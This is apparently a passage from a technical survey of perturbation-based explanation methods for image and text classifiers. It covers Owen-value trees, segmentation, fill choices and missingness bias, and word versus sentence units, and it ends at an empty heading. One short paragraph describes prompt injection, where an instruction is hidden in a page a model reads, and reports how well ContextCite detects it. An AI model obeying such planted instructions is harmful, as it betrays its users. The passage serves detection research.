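In the dog photograph, the first split could separate the dog from its surroundings and the second could separate the head from the body. The earlier examples include every output we need except the one for the body alone, which we can set at 0.30.

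| Visible without the head | Output | Output with the head added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Body | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Surroundings | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Body and surroundings | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The head's value is the average difference, 0.56. The body's value, computed the same way, is 0.235. They add up to 0.795, exactly the Shapley value of the undivided dog, and the value of the surroundings stays at 0.055. With LIME, by contrast, cutting the dog in two changed its total from 0.80 to 0.74. Within one tree, then, a finer division adds detail without changing the coarser scores. A different tree can still give different values, because this one includes no test of the head with the ball visible and the grass removed.

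The restriction greatly reduces the number of evaluations. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026), which builds its tree from segmentations at several levels, gives an example with 50 features, where exact Shapley values require $2^{50}$ evaluations and a three-level tree with 2, 5 and 5 branches requires 4,096.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, build a tree for each picture without a learned model. Starting from single pixels, their program keeps merging the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

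$$\text{colour range}^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}},$$

computed for the merged region, until one region is left. The explainer then works from the top down. It splits whichever part has the largest total value and stops when it has used up a fixed number of model evaluations. This concentrates the detail where the evidence seems to be, which no division fixed in advance can do. It also has a blind spot. When opposite effects cancel within a part, as with the dog's ear and the cat's tail, the part's total is zero, and the explainer has no reason to split it.

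Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT in seven experiments with between 274 and 621 pictures each, covering image classification, object detection, facial attributes and defects in hazelnuts. The most informative baseline is the explainer in the shap package that halves the picture into rectangles. It uses the same Owen formula and had the same budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations, so the two methods differ mainly in their trees. Averaged over the experiments, ShapBPT's picture-based tree did better on insertion, on deletion and on two measures of overlap with the object's outline. But the rectangles did slightly better on insertion for a ResNet-50, and ShapBPT led on most but not all measures in object detection. This is better evidence for image-dependent parts than the EAC comparison, because both methods used the same formula.

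On 100 pictures, removing the colour term from the merging rule lowered the best overlap with the object's outline by 24%, while removing the perimeter term lowered it by 4%.

In a preference test, 20 graduate students ranked four explanations for each of four pictures. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM (a method based on a network's internal activations) in 33%, LIME in 10% and the rectangles in 6%. Only ShapBPT's lead over the rectangles was significant at the 5% level. Participants said they liked the crisp, clean presentation, which again concerns how the explanation looks more than how the classifier works.

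SAM's masks don't fit this scheme because they overlap and don't nest. Rashid and colleagues tried SAM in ordinary LIME and found it better than Quickshift but much slower. They suggested painting the masks from largest to smallest and merging neighbouring regions into a tree, but left this for future work.

### When the evidence is not an object

A classifier may recognise a zebra by its stripes, and no object mask separates the stripes from the zebra. Knab and colleagues come close to testing this with a picture of a cross between a horse and a zebra, which EfficientNetB4 labelled "zebra". The first round of DSEG-LIME highlighted the whole animal, which would fit a classifier that relies on the outline of the body equally well. The second round highlighted the regions with zebra-like patterns. A hierarchy can therefore pick out part of an object, provided SAM has drawn a mask around that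 part. If a texture covers the whole object, even a deeper hierarchy can't separate texture from shape, because removing any part removes both.

Evidence may also lie outside the object or along its border. When Knab and colleagues kept only the highlighted parts, ViT-384 predicted the same class in just 37 of 100 pictures with SAM's segments (27 with SLIC's). Either this network relies on the surroundings or the artificial background disrupts its predictions, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two. Rashid and colleagues found that, for a similar network, ShapBPT concentrated importance on the object while other methods spread it over the background. They describe the other maps as confused, but overlap with the object's outline can't show this, because a map should highlight the background if the network uses it. ShapBPT's better insertion and deletion scores are more relevant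 support.

None of these experiments used a classifier deliberately built to rely on texture, a border or a fragment. The only experiment with a known correct answer, in *ShapBPT*, replaced the classifier with a formula that outputs the visible share of the object's pixels. The picture-based tree beat the rectangles at every budget, but the formula depends on the whole object, so the result does not show how the tree would perform with a classifier that relies on one of those other features.

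The segmenter's own mistakes are easier to document. For a hermit crab on sand, SAM returned the whole picture as one segment, so DSEG-LIME had nothing to compare, while SLIC still gave LIME usable parts. *Segment Anything Is Not Always Perfect* (2023) found that the original SAM's automatic mode returned nothing on eye images where it was supposed to find the optic disc and cup. Sun and colleagues also saw weaker results outside everyday photographs and expect EAC to perform worse when the masks are poor. Specialised or newer segmenters may do better, but a user with an unusual kind of image should look at the masks before reading the scores. The 500-pixel limit in DSEG-LIME needs the same care, because in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels it is about 1% of the area, the size of the skin mark in the earlier example.

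Object masks also require a choice of granularity. *Superpixel Segmentation* (2024) ran SAM on a standard set of photographs with four grids of points. The coarsest grid, 8×8, gave an average of 26 objects per picture, and the finest, 64×64, gave 71. All of these may be reasonable outlines of things in the picture, but they don't show which level of detail the classifier uses.

Names could give users more control over the level. SAM's original masks have no labels, so a reader has to supply the word "dog". *SAM 3* (2025) accepts short noun phrases such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for every matching object. An analyst could ask for "head" and "collar" and get parts with those names. But the chosen phrases then limit the explanation, so an analyst who asks only for "wolf" will get no separate part for the snow.

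## Experiments on how a part is removed

A convolutional network slides small filters over the whole picture and can't skip a removed superpixel, so it responds to the fill as well as to the loss of the original pixels. If greying out the dog's head lowers the output for "dog" from 0.90 to 0.40, part of that drop comes from the missing head, but part may come from a kind of grey patch that wasn't in the training data, and the score combines the two effects. The same is true of signals and of tables, where lime replaces a value with one drawn from another bin.

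Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) came close to isolating the effect of the fill in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. They slid a grey square of 53×53 pixels across 1,000 photographs and looked at the positions where it lay outside the object's bounding box. The probability of the correct class still changed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 when a generative model filled the square with plausible content. Some of the background may matter to the network, but that can't easily explain why grey had about twice the effect.

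### Eight fills on a hundred photographs

Sokol and Flach compared eight fills on 100 random photographs from ImageNet, using Inception v3, a convolutional network. They resized each photograph to 256×256 pixels and used SLIC to divide it into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 superpixels. Six fills were fixed colours: black, white, red, green, blue and pink. Another gave each removed superpixel its own random colour, and the last gave each one its mean colour, as lime does by default.

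For every number of removed superpixels, from none to all, they drew 20 random patterns. They then computed the mean squared change, from before to after the removal, in the probability of the class that the network originally ranked first. The squared change is 0.01 for a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 and 0.49 for a fall from 0.8 to 0.1.

The mean colour changed the output least, and the difference between its effect and that of the other seven fills grew as the number of superpixels rose from 5 to 40. The other seven, even the random colours, had similar effects at every granularity.

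The network classified one photograph as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. Filling all but one of the superpixels with mean colours lowered the probability only to 77%, while filling them with black lowered it to 9%. Sokol and Flach (2020) report in *LIMEtree* that the network's top predictions for the blackened picture were Siberian husky (59%) and chihuahua (17%), so the three dog breeds together had 85% of the probability. The black fill had mostly shifted the prediction from one breed to others, and an explanation of "Eskimo dog" would therefore describe that shift more than the detection of a dog.

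The mean fill keeps each superpixel's average colour, so the border between two neighbouring superpixels stays visible wherever their averages differ. The filled superpixels form a coarse mosaic of the photograph. Smaller superpixels bring the mosaic closer to the original, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. With one pixel per superpixel, the mean fill would return the original photograph and every score would be zero. A fixed colour erases the borders between neighbouring removed superpixels, but the outline between removed and kept areas remains.

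When parts are filled with their mean colours, changing the granularity also changes how thoroughly the fill removes each part's content. Going from 10 superpixels to 68 makes the parts smaller and the removal weaker, and both lower the scores. This may also have affected Knab and colleagues' comparison of SAM with classical superpixels, which used mean colours. A mask around a whole object usually contains more colours than a SLIC superpixel, so the mean fill probably erased more from SAM's segments. That could account for some of SAM's lead on the test of removing the highlighted parts.

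Sokol and Flach advise against filling removed parts with mean colours. Their experiment supports this advice by showing that such a fill often removes little, but it doesn't show that black removes the right amount. A large squared difference can come from lost information or from the network's response to black shapes.

### Blacked-out patches and dropped tokens

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied that response in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* and called it missingness bias. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a small vision transformer (ViT-S) on ImageNet, then removed 16×16-pixel patches from 10,000 validation pictures.

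For the ResNet, the researchers painted the removed patches black. The transformer cuts a picture into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so they dropped the tokens of the removed patches without replacing them.

With half the patches black, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least salient patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most new predictions were unrelated to its content. The transformer kept its original prediction much longer, and when it changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

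Filling the patches with the dataset's mean colour or with random colours gave similar results to filling them with black. Blurring reduced the bias but left information in the patches. Blacking out SLIC superpixels also produced the bias. The bias was weaker with very large patches.

To test how fill colour affects LIME, Jain and colleagues explained the same predictions with eight different colours and compared the top-scoring patches for each pair of colours. For the ResNet, the explanations agreed little more than random ones would. This result can be reconciled with Sokol and Flach's finding that fixed colours behave alike, because they measured the average size of the change in output. Two colours can lower the output equally on average and still give high scores to different patches. Some of the disagreement between colours may also come from sampling noise, because 1,000 samples are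 few for 196 patches.

The researchers also removed the top-scoring patches and counted how often the prediction changed. For the transformer, its own explanations clearly did best. For the ResNet, its own explanations did about as well as random ones or those made for the transformer. The ResNet's explanations may still have been informative, because this test also blacks out patches, and if almost any set of black patches changes the prediction, no ranking can do much better than random.

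Training the ResNet on pictures with half their patches blacked out largely solved the problem. But the explanations then describe the retrained network, which may not work like the original.

Later work casts doubt on the idea that transformers avoid the bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a vision transformer that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" once irrelevant patches are black, although the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias, following Jain and colleagues, by comparing how often the model predicts each class $c$ on masked and on clean inputs:

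$$\sum_c P_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{masked}}(c)}{P_{\text{clean}}(c)}.$$

If a model classifies half of the clean scans and 90% of the masked ones as healthy, the bias is 0.37. The bias is zero whenever the share of scans in each predicted class stays the same, so it does not reflect errors that cancel out across the dataset.

On one of the three collections of medical images, the bias was 0.170 when removed patches were filled with black and 0.097 when they were filled with the mean colour. An attention mask, which stops the transformer from using the removed patches, only lowered it from 0.170 to 0.150. On two tables of medical data, XGBoost, a tree-based model, has built-in handling of missing values, but using it increased the bias. A model that accepts missing parts can therefore still be biased by them.

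Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that takes little compute. It applies a linear transformation to the model's raw class scores, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the clean originals. On the same images, it lowered the bias to 0.009. But the fitting target is the original prediction even when the mask hides the tumour, and as with retraining, the explanation describes the corrected model rather than the original.

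### Blurred and repainted parts

Agarwal and Nguyen masked the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways, and checked how often Inception v3 still predicted the correct class.

| Fill in place of the bird | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generative inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

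Blur left the most evidence for the original class. On a separate set of 2,000 photographs, the average probability of that class was 0.32 even after the entire picture was blurred. When blur is the fill, the scores can't account for this probability, because it remains when every part counts as absent. *IBO* (2024), which uses microscope images of tissue, also warns that blurring obscures features without eliminating them.

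Replacing a bird in an image with grey removes its colours and texture but leaves its outline. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) treats such outlines as leaked information about the class. It proposes noisy linear imputation, which estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings and adds noise. A network trained to tell filled pixels from original ones did much worse with this method than with a fixed fill value.

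Noise gave the fewest correct predictions, but it may have disrupted the network as well as removing the bird, so the table doesn't rank the removal methods by quality.

Agarwal and Nguyen replaced LIME's grey fill with the output of DeepFill-v1, a generative inpainter (a network that completes pictures with plausible content), and left the rest of the method unchanged. With grey fill, the classifier assigned about a fifth of 100,000 perturbed pictures to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods, a mushroom. With inpainting, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes.

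Inpainting the removed parts also made LIME's explanations vary less between random seeds. In a photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog, filling the removed parts with grey left the predicted probability of "kuvasz" close to zero for nearly every sample, whichever parts were missing, so LIME had almost no variation to fit. With inpainting, the probability stayed high unless the dog's eye was removed, and LIME highlighted the eye in every run.

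Other gains were smaller. The error in locating the object fell from 28.05% to 26.55%, and the deletion score improved from 0.136 to 0.117. The deletion test used a constant fill, not the fill that produced the explanations, so the improvement didn't come from using the same fill for both.

The main objection to inpainting is that it may restore the evidence it was meant to remove. When a square covered part of a freight car, DeepFill completed the car. The grey square had lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.83 to 0.39, and the inpainted version lowered it less. An analyst can't tell from the smaller drop alone whether the hidden part was unimportant to the network or the inpainter had restored it. Grey can mislead in the opposite direction. When LIME greyed out much of the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003.

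An inpainter can also add evidence. When DeepFill was used to paint a background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks to the background. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a more recent kind of generator, to repaint regions as the class that the classifier ranks second. It repaints at most half of the image, because the generator often just adds another object when it repaints more. Roughly half of the samples lime draws for an image would exceed this limit.

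*Inpainting Insights* (2026) combines LIME with inpainting and enlarges each hole so that it overlaps neighbouring superpixels, which hides leftover outlines of the removed object. It reports more realistic pictures and more consistent features deep inside the explained network. But the larger hole also removes pixels from parts that the presence vector marks as kept. Nor does realism answer the objection, since an analyst who wants to remove the evidence of a freight car doesn't want a convincing freight car painted in its place.

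### Deleted words and mask tokens

Text models accept inputs of different lengths, so a word can be deleted without a replacement, but deletion also moves the remaining words together and often breaks the grammar. Deleting "isn't" from "The ending isn't dull", for example, leaves "The ending dull", and such fragments are rare in training data made up of complete sentences.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways to remove tokens:

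- deleting them, which shortens the text;
- replacing each with a mask token, a special symbol for a hidden word;
- changing the attention mask, so that the other tokens can't use them;
- replacing the list of numbers that represents each token with zeros;
- averaging the predictions over words that a language model proposes for the gaps.

In one experiment, two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, were each trained ten times on two classification tasks, and 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens were removed at random. All five removal methods were applied to the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. The mask token and the attention mask did best. For RoBERTa on the sentiment of film reviews, deletion lost up to 4.72 percentage points more accuracy than the attention mask. For BERT on the same reviews, zeros did up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. Averaging over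 proposed words was often more than 10 points behind the best method.

Hase and colleagues take lower accuracy as a sign that the altered texts lie further outside the training distribution. This is reasonable evidence against deletion, the default in lime, but accuracy is an imperfect measure of distance from that distribution because it also depends on what information the text loses or gains. Deletion removes a word and any sign of where it was, which a mask token preserves. A language model that proposes replacement words can add new evidence, such as "wonderful" or "awful" in "The film was ___". Its texts look the most natural of the five removal methods, yet the model being tested did worst on them.

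The mask token also had an advantage with these two models because both had learned from texts with masked words before their training for classification. Models that generate text one token at a time, such as GPT-2, usually have no mask token. *SyntaxShap* (2024) tested explanations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by either blocking attention to the unimportant tokens or replacing them with random ones. Random tokens made the explanations seem slightly less faithful for GPT-2, while the choice hardly mattered for Mistral. The ranking of the explanation methods stayed the same for both models. The test did not include deletion.

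Hase and colleagues object to unfamiliar inputs because readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. They concede that replacing the words clearly causes the change in output. Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. A word's score depends on the output for a lone mask token, which the model never learned to classify. If two training runs both give "good" a positive probability of 0.95, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other 0.90, "good" scores 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second. This difference comes only from the random start of training.

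As a remedy, they add to the training data a copy of each text with at least half of its tokens removed. Accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average.

The retraining also made explanations look worse. In a task with yes-or-no questions about a passage, a random search found sets of words whose removal lowered the ordinary models' confidence by an average of 55.8 points. For the retrained models, the average drop was 31.6 points. A large drop after deletion is usually taken as a sign of a good explanation, but much of the ordinary models' drop seems to have come from the unfamiliar input.

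### Which question each fill answers

| Fill | Question that the score answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour of the part, or blur | How much does the output depend on detail within the part? | Colours and outlines remain |
| One fixed colour | What happens if a flat patch covers the part? | The network responds to the patch |
| Inpainting or proposed words | What does the part add to what the rest already suggests? | The fill restores or invents evidence |
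| Dropped tokens or attention mask | What is the output for the remaining parts alone? | The model handles gaps badly |
| Deleted words | What is the output for the shortened text? | Broken grammar and shifted positions |
| Mask token | What is the output if a word is there but hidden? | The model never learned the token |

In principle, KernelSHAP measures something close to what a part adds. It requires an expected output, so an analyst would average over several inpainted versions instead of using one. Completing the freight car is a mistake if the analyst wants to know which pixels the network used, but not if the analyst wants to know what a part adds, because half a car makes the other half likely.

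No fill is neutral for every model, because whether a fill counts as evidence for a class depends on what the model has learned. A black patch looks like ordinary background in a brain scan but adds a strange shape to a photograph of a meadow. Dropping tokens comes closest to being neutral, since nothing replaces the missing part, but most of the bias remained on the medical images even when a transformer was kept from using the removed patches.

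An analyst can at least check how much the fill matters by repeating the explanation with a very different fill and by filling an area that should be irrelevant. If a grey square on empty background changes the output by 0.09, a score of 0.05 for a superpixel filled with grey is weak evidence that the network used the superpixel's original content.

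## Experiments on words, phrases and sentences

An analyst can divide a text at several levels before removing parts of it. An example text is the one-line review "The plot is not bad, but the ending is bad."

| Part | Number in the review | What a score can show | What a score can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 43 | Reliance on a digit, an emoji or a spelling | The effect of a meaning, since most removals only create misspellings |
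| Subword token | About 12 | Reliance on a piece of a word, such as "un" in "unhappy" | The effect of the whole word |
| Word type | 8 | The effect of both occurrences of "bad" together | Which "bad" matters |
| Word position | 10 | Which "bad" matters | That "not" and "bad" work as a pair |
| Phrase | Depends on where someone draws the borders | The joint effect of "not bad" | The share of each word |
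| Sentence | 1 | The effect of a whole statement | Anything within the statement |

Some reasons for a prediction can't be tied to a particular word, phrase or sentence. For example, a model may classify a review as negative because of its sarcastic tone, which doesn't come from any single stretch of text. Madsen and colleagues note that an explanation can't be very abstract if it has to refer to specific tokens.

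### "Not bad" as two parts or one

Suppose "not bad" is the only opinion in a review, and the model's score for "positive" depends on which of the two words remain:

| Words kept | Positive score |
|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.7 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

If the words are separate parts and all four texts have equal weight, each coefficient is the mean score with the word minus the mean score without it:

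$$w_{\text{not}} = \frac{0.7+0.4}{2} - \frac{0.1+0.5}{2} = +0.25, \qquad w_{\text{bad}} = \frac{0.7+0.1}{2} - \frac{0.4+0.5}{2} = -0.05.$$

"Bad" seems almost irrelevant because its two large effects nearly cancel. It raises the score by 0.3 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is missing, for an average of −0.05. KernelSHAP gives the same values here. The surrogate's R² is only 0.35, so the analyst can at least see that the two numbers describe the model badly.

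If the phrase is one part, its score is 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.20. That is exactly what the phrase adds to the review, but it doesn't show that the model handles negation. A cruder model that adds 0.2 whenever "not" appears and ignores "bad" would also give the phrase +0.20, and it would raise the score of "not good" too. Scoring the words separately distinguishes the two models, because for the cruder one "not" scores +0.20 and "bad" scores 0, with an R² of 1.

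Someone also has to find the phrases. A rule that pairs neighbouring words would catch "not bad" and miss "not at all bad".

### When the tokenizer chooses the parts

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. It usually keeps frequent words whole and splits rare words into several pieces. An explainer that scores tokens therefore divides some words and not others, for reasons unrelated to the prediction.

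The scores of word pieces can mislead in the same way as those of "not" and "bad". If the tokenizer cuts "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", removing "un" reverses the meaning. Scores can also shrink when a word is cut into more pieces, as they did for the shape detector. Suppose a model adds 1 to its output only when a certain word is intact. The word scores 1 if it is a single token, but if the tokenizer cuts it into four, each piece has a LIME score of 0.125 and a Shapley value of 0.25.

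A rare word can have the same effect on this model as a common synonym but look much weaker in a plot of token scores. Adding up the Shapley values of the rare word's tokens recovers its full effect, but adding up their LIME scores recovers only half of it when the word has four tokens.

Languages other than English are more exposed to this problem. A tokenizer built mostly from English text tends to cut words of other languages into more pieces, so a sentence and its translation can get different token scores even if the model treats them alike. The extra pieces also require more samples. In languages that build long words by adding many endings, the pieces may not match the units of meaning. The Turkish word "evlerimizde" ("in our houses") combines "ev" (house), "ler" (plural), "imiz" (our) and "de" (in). A tokenizer that cuts it into "evler" and "imizde" produces one score for "houses"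 and one for "our" and "in" together. These examples only show how the effect arises, because its size in a real multilingual model depends on how the model responds to damaged words, which a calculation can't predict.

An analyst can avoid much of the problem by removing all the tokens of a word together. The tokenizer still affects the result because it has to split the shortened text again. For example, lime deletes a word but keeps the spaces on both sides, and some tokenizers turn the resulting double space into an extra token.

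*When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) tested the word labels in SHAP and LIME plots for Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are written from right to left. Zia and Malik rendered 200 words per language with the default settings and had a text-recognition program read them back. The character error rate was between 0.82 and 0.98, mostly because the plots reversed the letters or failed to join them. A common workaround raised the error rate for Urdu slightly, to 0.998. The scores were valid, but a reader couldn't tell which word each one belonged to.

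### Early tests of longer stretches of text

Two studies that predate the current generation of language models tested stretches of text longer than a word. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, introduced LIMSSE, a variant of LIME for networks that are sensitive to word order. LIMSSE draws 3,000 runs of one to six consecutive words from the document, rather than deleting words at random, and fits a linear model to the network's outputs for those runs. It still scores each word position. From "The film was not bad at all", LIMSSE can draw "was not bad" but not "The film was bad", because that skips a word.

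To test explanations without human annotations, Poerner and colleagues built hybrid documents by shuffling sentences from a collection of newsgroup posts and joining them ten at a time. A network then assigned a topic to each document. An explanation counted as a hit if its highest-scoring word came from a post on the predicted topic. They did the same with Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, where the network predicted the sentiment.

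In another test, networks read the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Here a hit meant the highest-scoring word was the verb's subject. The table gives the share of hits for two types of recurrent network, GRU and LSTM, on the newsgroup documents and on the verbs whose number the networks predicted correctly.

| Method | Topic, GRU | Topic, LSTM | Verb, GRU | Verb, LSTM |
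|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Delete one word | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Delete seven words | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Random word | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

In the "seven words" row, the researchers deleted each run of seven words containing a given word and averaged the changes in output. For the LSTM, this method found the topic far more often than deleting single words did, but it found the subject of the verb less often. Several words close together usually indicate the topic, so deleting one changes little. Whether a verb is singular or plural depends on one word, its subject, which a long deletion removes together with its neighbours.

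LIMSSE failed on the verbs for a related reason. In "the link provided by the editor above", the subject is "link", but one version of LIMSSE gave "editor" the highest score. A short run of words that contains any singular noun makes the network predict a singular verb, whether or not the noun is the subject. LIMSSE did about as well as a rule that always picks the word just before the verb.

The comparison doesn't include ordinary LIME, so it can't show that intact runs of words work better than texts with words removed at random. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that the hybrid documents are also an imperfect test, because a positive review can contain negative sentences.

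Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, tested whole sentences. They first examined how unusual a text becomes for BERT after a removal, using BERT's single embedding of each text. From each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, they removed either one random sentence or the same number of words scattered across the passage. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the original and altered sets of embeddings, which is the least average movement that turns one set of points into the other. The distance was 8.6 for scattered words and 4.1 for sentences.

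Next, they trained a classifier to tell altered texts from originals by their embeddings, using four language models and texts from Wikipedia, Amazon, Reddit and the *New York Times*. The classifier recognised texts with five words missing more easily than texts with a sentence missing, although the average sentence in the Wikipedia passages has 27 words. For every model except RoBERTa, it could barely detect a missing sentence. This is good evidence that removing a sentence keeps a text more natural than removing scattered words, but the remaining text can still lack a fact that it depends on.

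Using sentences instead of words also sharply reduces the number of parts. The average passage has 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences, which allows about $2.8 \times 10^{41}$ presence vectors for words and 34 for sentences. Twenty samples cover 58% of the sentence combinations and practically none of the word combinations. The practical difference is smaller, because a linear surrogate doesn't need every combination. It has about 139 coefficients for words and six for sentences, and without a penalty on the coefficients it needs at least that many samples.

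Rychener and colleagues then compared GUTEK, their sentence-based explainer, with LIME on the QUACKIE benchmark. The models had to decide whether a passage answers a question, and a good explanation should pick out the sentence that contains the answer. The researchers added up LIME's word scores in each sentence. The table shows each method's overlap with the correct sentence, in percent, for the two models they explained.

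| Explainer | Samples | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK, sentences | 10 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| LIME, words | 10 | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| LIME, words | 100 | 58.0 | 69.9 |

GUTEK wins by a wide margin, but the test favours it because the correct answer is always a sentence and ten samples are far too few for more than a hundred words. Rychener and colleagues tried LIME with 1,000 samples on a subset, and it still scored lower, which is a stronger result. GUTEK also samples differently, removing as few sentences as possible and giving every sample the same weight, so its lead may not come entirely from using sentences instead of words.

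In a negative film review from the same study, LIME marked the word "worst", while GUTEK marked the sentence around it. The sentence showed that the review was about the worst villain and not the worst screenplay, but it didn't identify "worst" as the word that mattered. Rychener and colleagues suggest using words as the units for short texts such as tweets, and paragraphs for very long texts whose sentences depend on each other.

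### Sentences in a language model's prompt

Current language models often answer questions from pages of supplied text, and sentences have become a common part for explaining such answers. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, keep the answer fixed and measure how its probability changes when sentences disappear from the supplied text. Their method, also called ContextCite, has four steps:

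1. Divide the supplied text into sentences.
2. Keep each sentence with a probability of one half, and repeat this to get, for example, 32 shortened texts.
3. Compute the probability $p$ that the model would give the original answer, or one statement in it, after each shortened text.
4. Fit a linear surrogate to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ with Lasso, and use its coefficients as the scores.

The logarithm stretches the range of probabilities, which suits a linear model better. A $p$ of 0.5 becomes 0, and a $p$ of 0.99 becomes 4.6.

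In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the supplied text has 98 sentences. Thirty-two results can't determine 98 coefficients unless most of them are zero, which is what Lasso assumes. This assumption is often realistic for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that usually only a few sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. The Antarctica example had two such sentences, and the effect of removing both was almost equal to the sum of the effects of removing each separately, which isn't the case for "not" and "bad".

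The researchers computed the Spearman correlation between the effects the scores predict for new random removals and the actual effects. They also measured how far the answer's probability falls without the highest-scoring sentences. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. With 32 shortened texts, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out, which removes one sentence at a time. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B gave similar results.

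With words as parts, the scores predicted the effect of removals less well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer depends on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do. Both would make a sparse linear surrogate less accurate. But they tested words on a different set of questions, so some of the gap may come from the data. The word scores could still be useful. For a question about field goals in a football report, "26" in "26-yard field goal" scored highest, and a sentence score couldn't have singled it out.

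Sentences work especially well for tasks such as detecting prompt injection attacks. In these attacks, someone hides an instruction to the model in a page it will read, and the instruction usually fills a sentence or more. The article reports that ContextCite ranked the injected text first in over 95% of cases. Its appendix gives 98.8% for Llama-3-8B but only 85% and 90% for two kinds of attack on Phi-3-mini.

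Sentences still depend on each other. One of the supplied texts introduces the musician Steven Wilson in one sentence and refers to him as "he" in the next. Removing the first sentence makes "he" seem to refer to someone else, so the first sentence's score partly reflects the change in the second sentence's meaning.

Later methods try to reduce the computation required. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) criticizes methods like ContextCite for having to fit a new surrogate for every example. Its method, AT2, learns once how much weight to give each of the model's attention heads, then computes scores from the attention weights. AT2 requires access to the model's internals.

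In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) developed a method for models that return only text. They trained one network to judge how well prompts and answers fit together, then used it to train a second network, ESCI, to pick out the prompt sentences behind a given sentence in the answer. As one baseline, they adapted LIME to score prompt sentences by how much the answer deteriorates without them.

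They tested both on short biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. They gave the model only the selected facts, then only the remaining facts, and used a separate model to judge how far each new text supported the original sentence. A larger gap between the two judgements is better.

| Selection of facts | Gap for Llama-3.1-8B | Gap for Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |
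| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.283 |

LIME performs slightly better than the new method for both models, and much better on two other measures that give higher scores for similar wording. LIME with sentences as parts is still a strong baseline ten years after its introduction. The study doesn't include a version of LIME that removes words, so it can't show how much using sentences contributed.

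ESCI's advantage is that, after 20,000 queries for training, it needs none to explain a prompt. Rezaee and colleagues gave LIME 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. But these prompts average only 15 sentences, and ContextCite worked with 32 queries for 98 sentences. If LIME also needed just 32, ESCI would use fewer in total only after 625 prompts. LIME may need more than 32 here, because generated text is a noisier signal than a probability.

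A high sentence score doesn't prove that a statement came from the supplied text. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removal scores can distinguish claims based on a supplied document from claims based on the model's training. It measured success by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. ContextCite, with 64 removals per claim, scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. According to the paper, removing a passage weakens the support for every possible answer, so the drop doesn't show where the chosen answer came from.

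*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tries to make this separation with scores from AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out. It sets negative scores to zero and converts the rest into shares that add up to 1. With $k$ parts, a part whose share is at least $1/k$ counts as a source in the text, and a part with a smaller share is treated as the model's prior knowledge. The result therefore depends on how finely the text is divided. With five parts, the threshold is 0.20, so a sentence with a share of 0.30 counts as a source. Joining the other four sentences into two longer parts raises the threshold to 0.33, and if the shares simply add up, the same sentence still has a share of 0.30 and no longer counts as a source.

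### From sentences down to words

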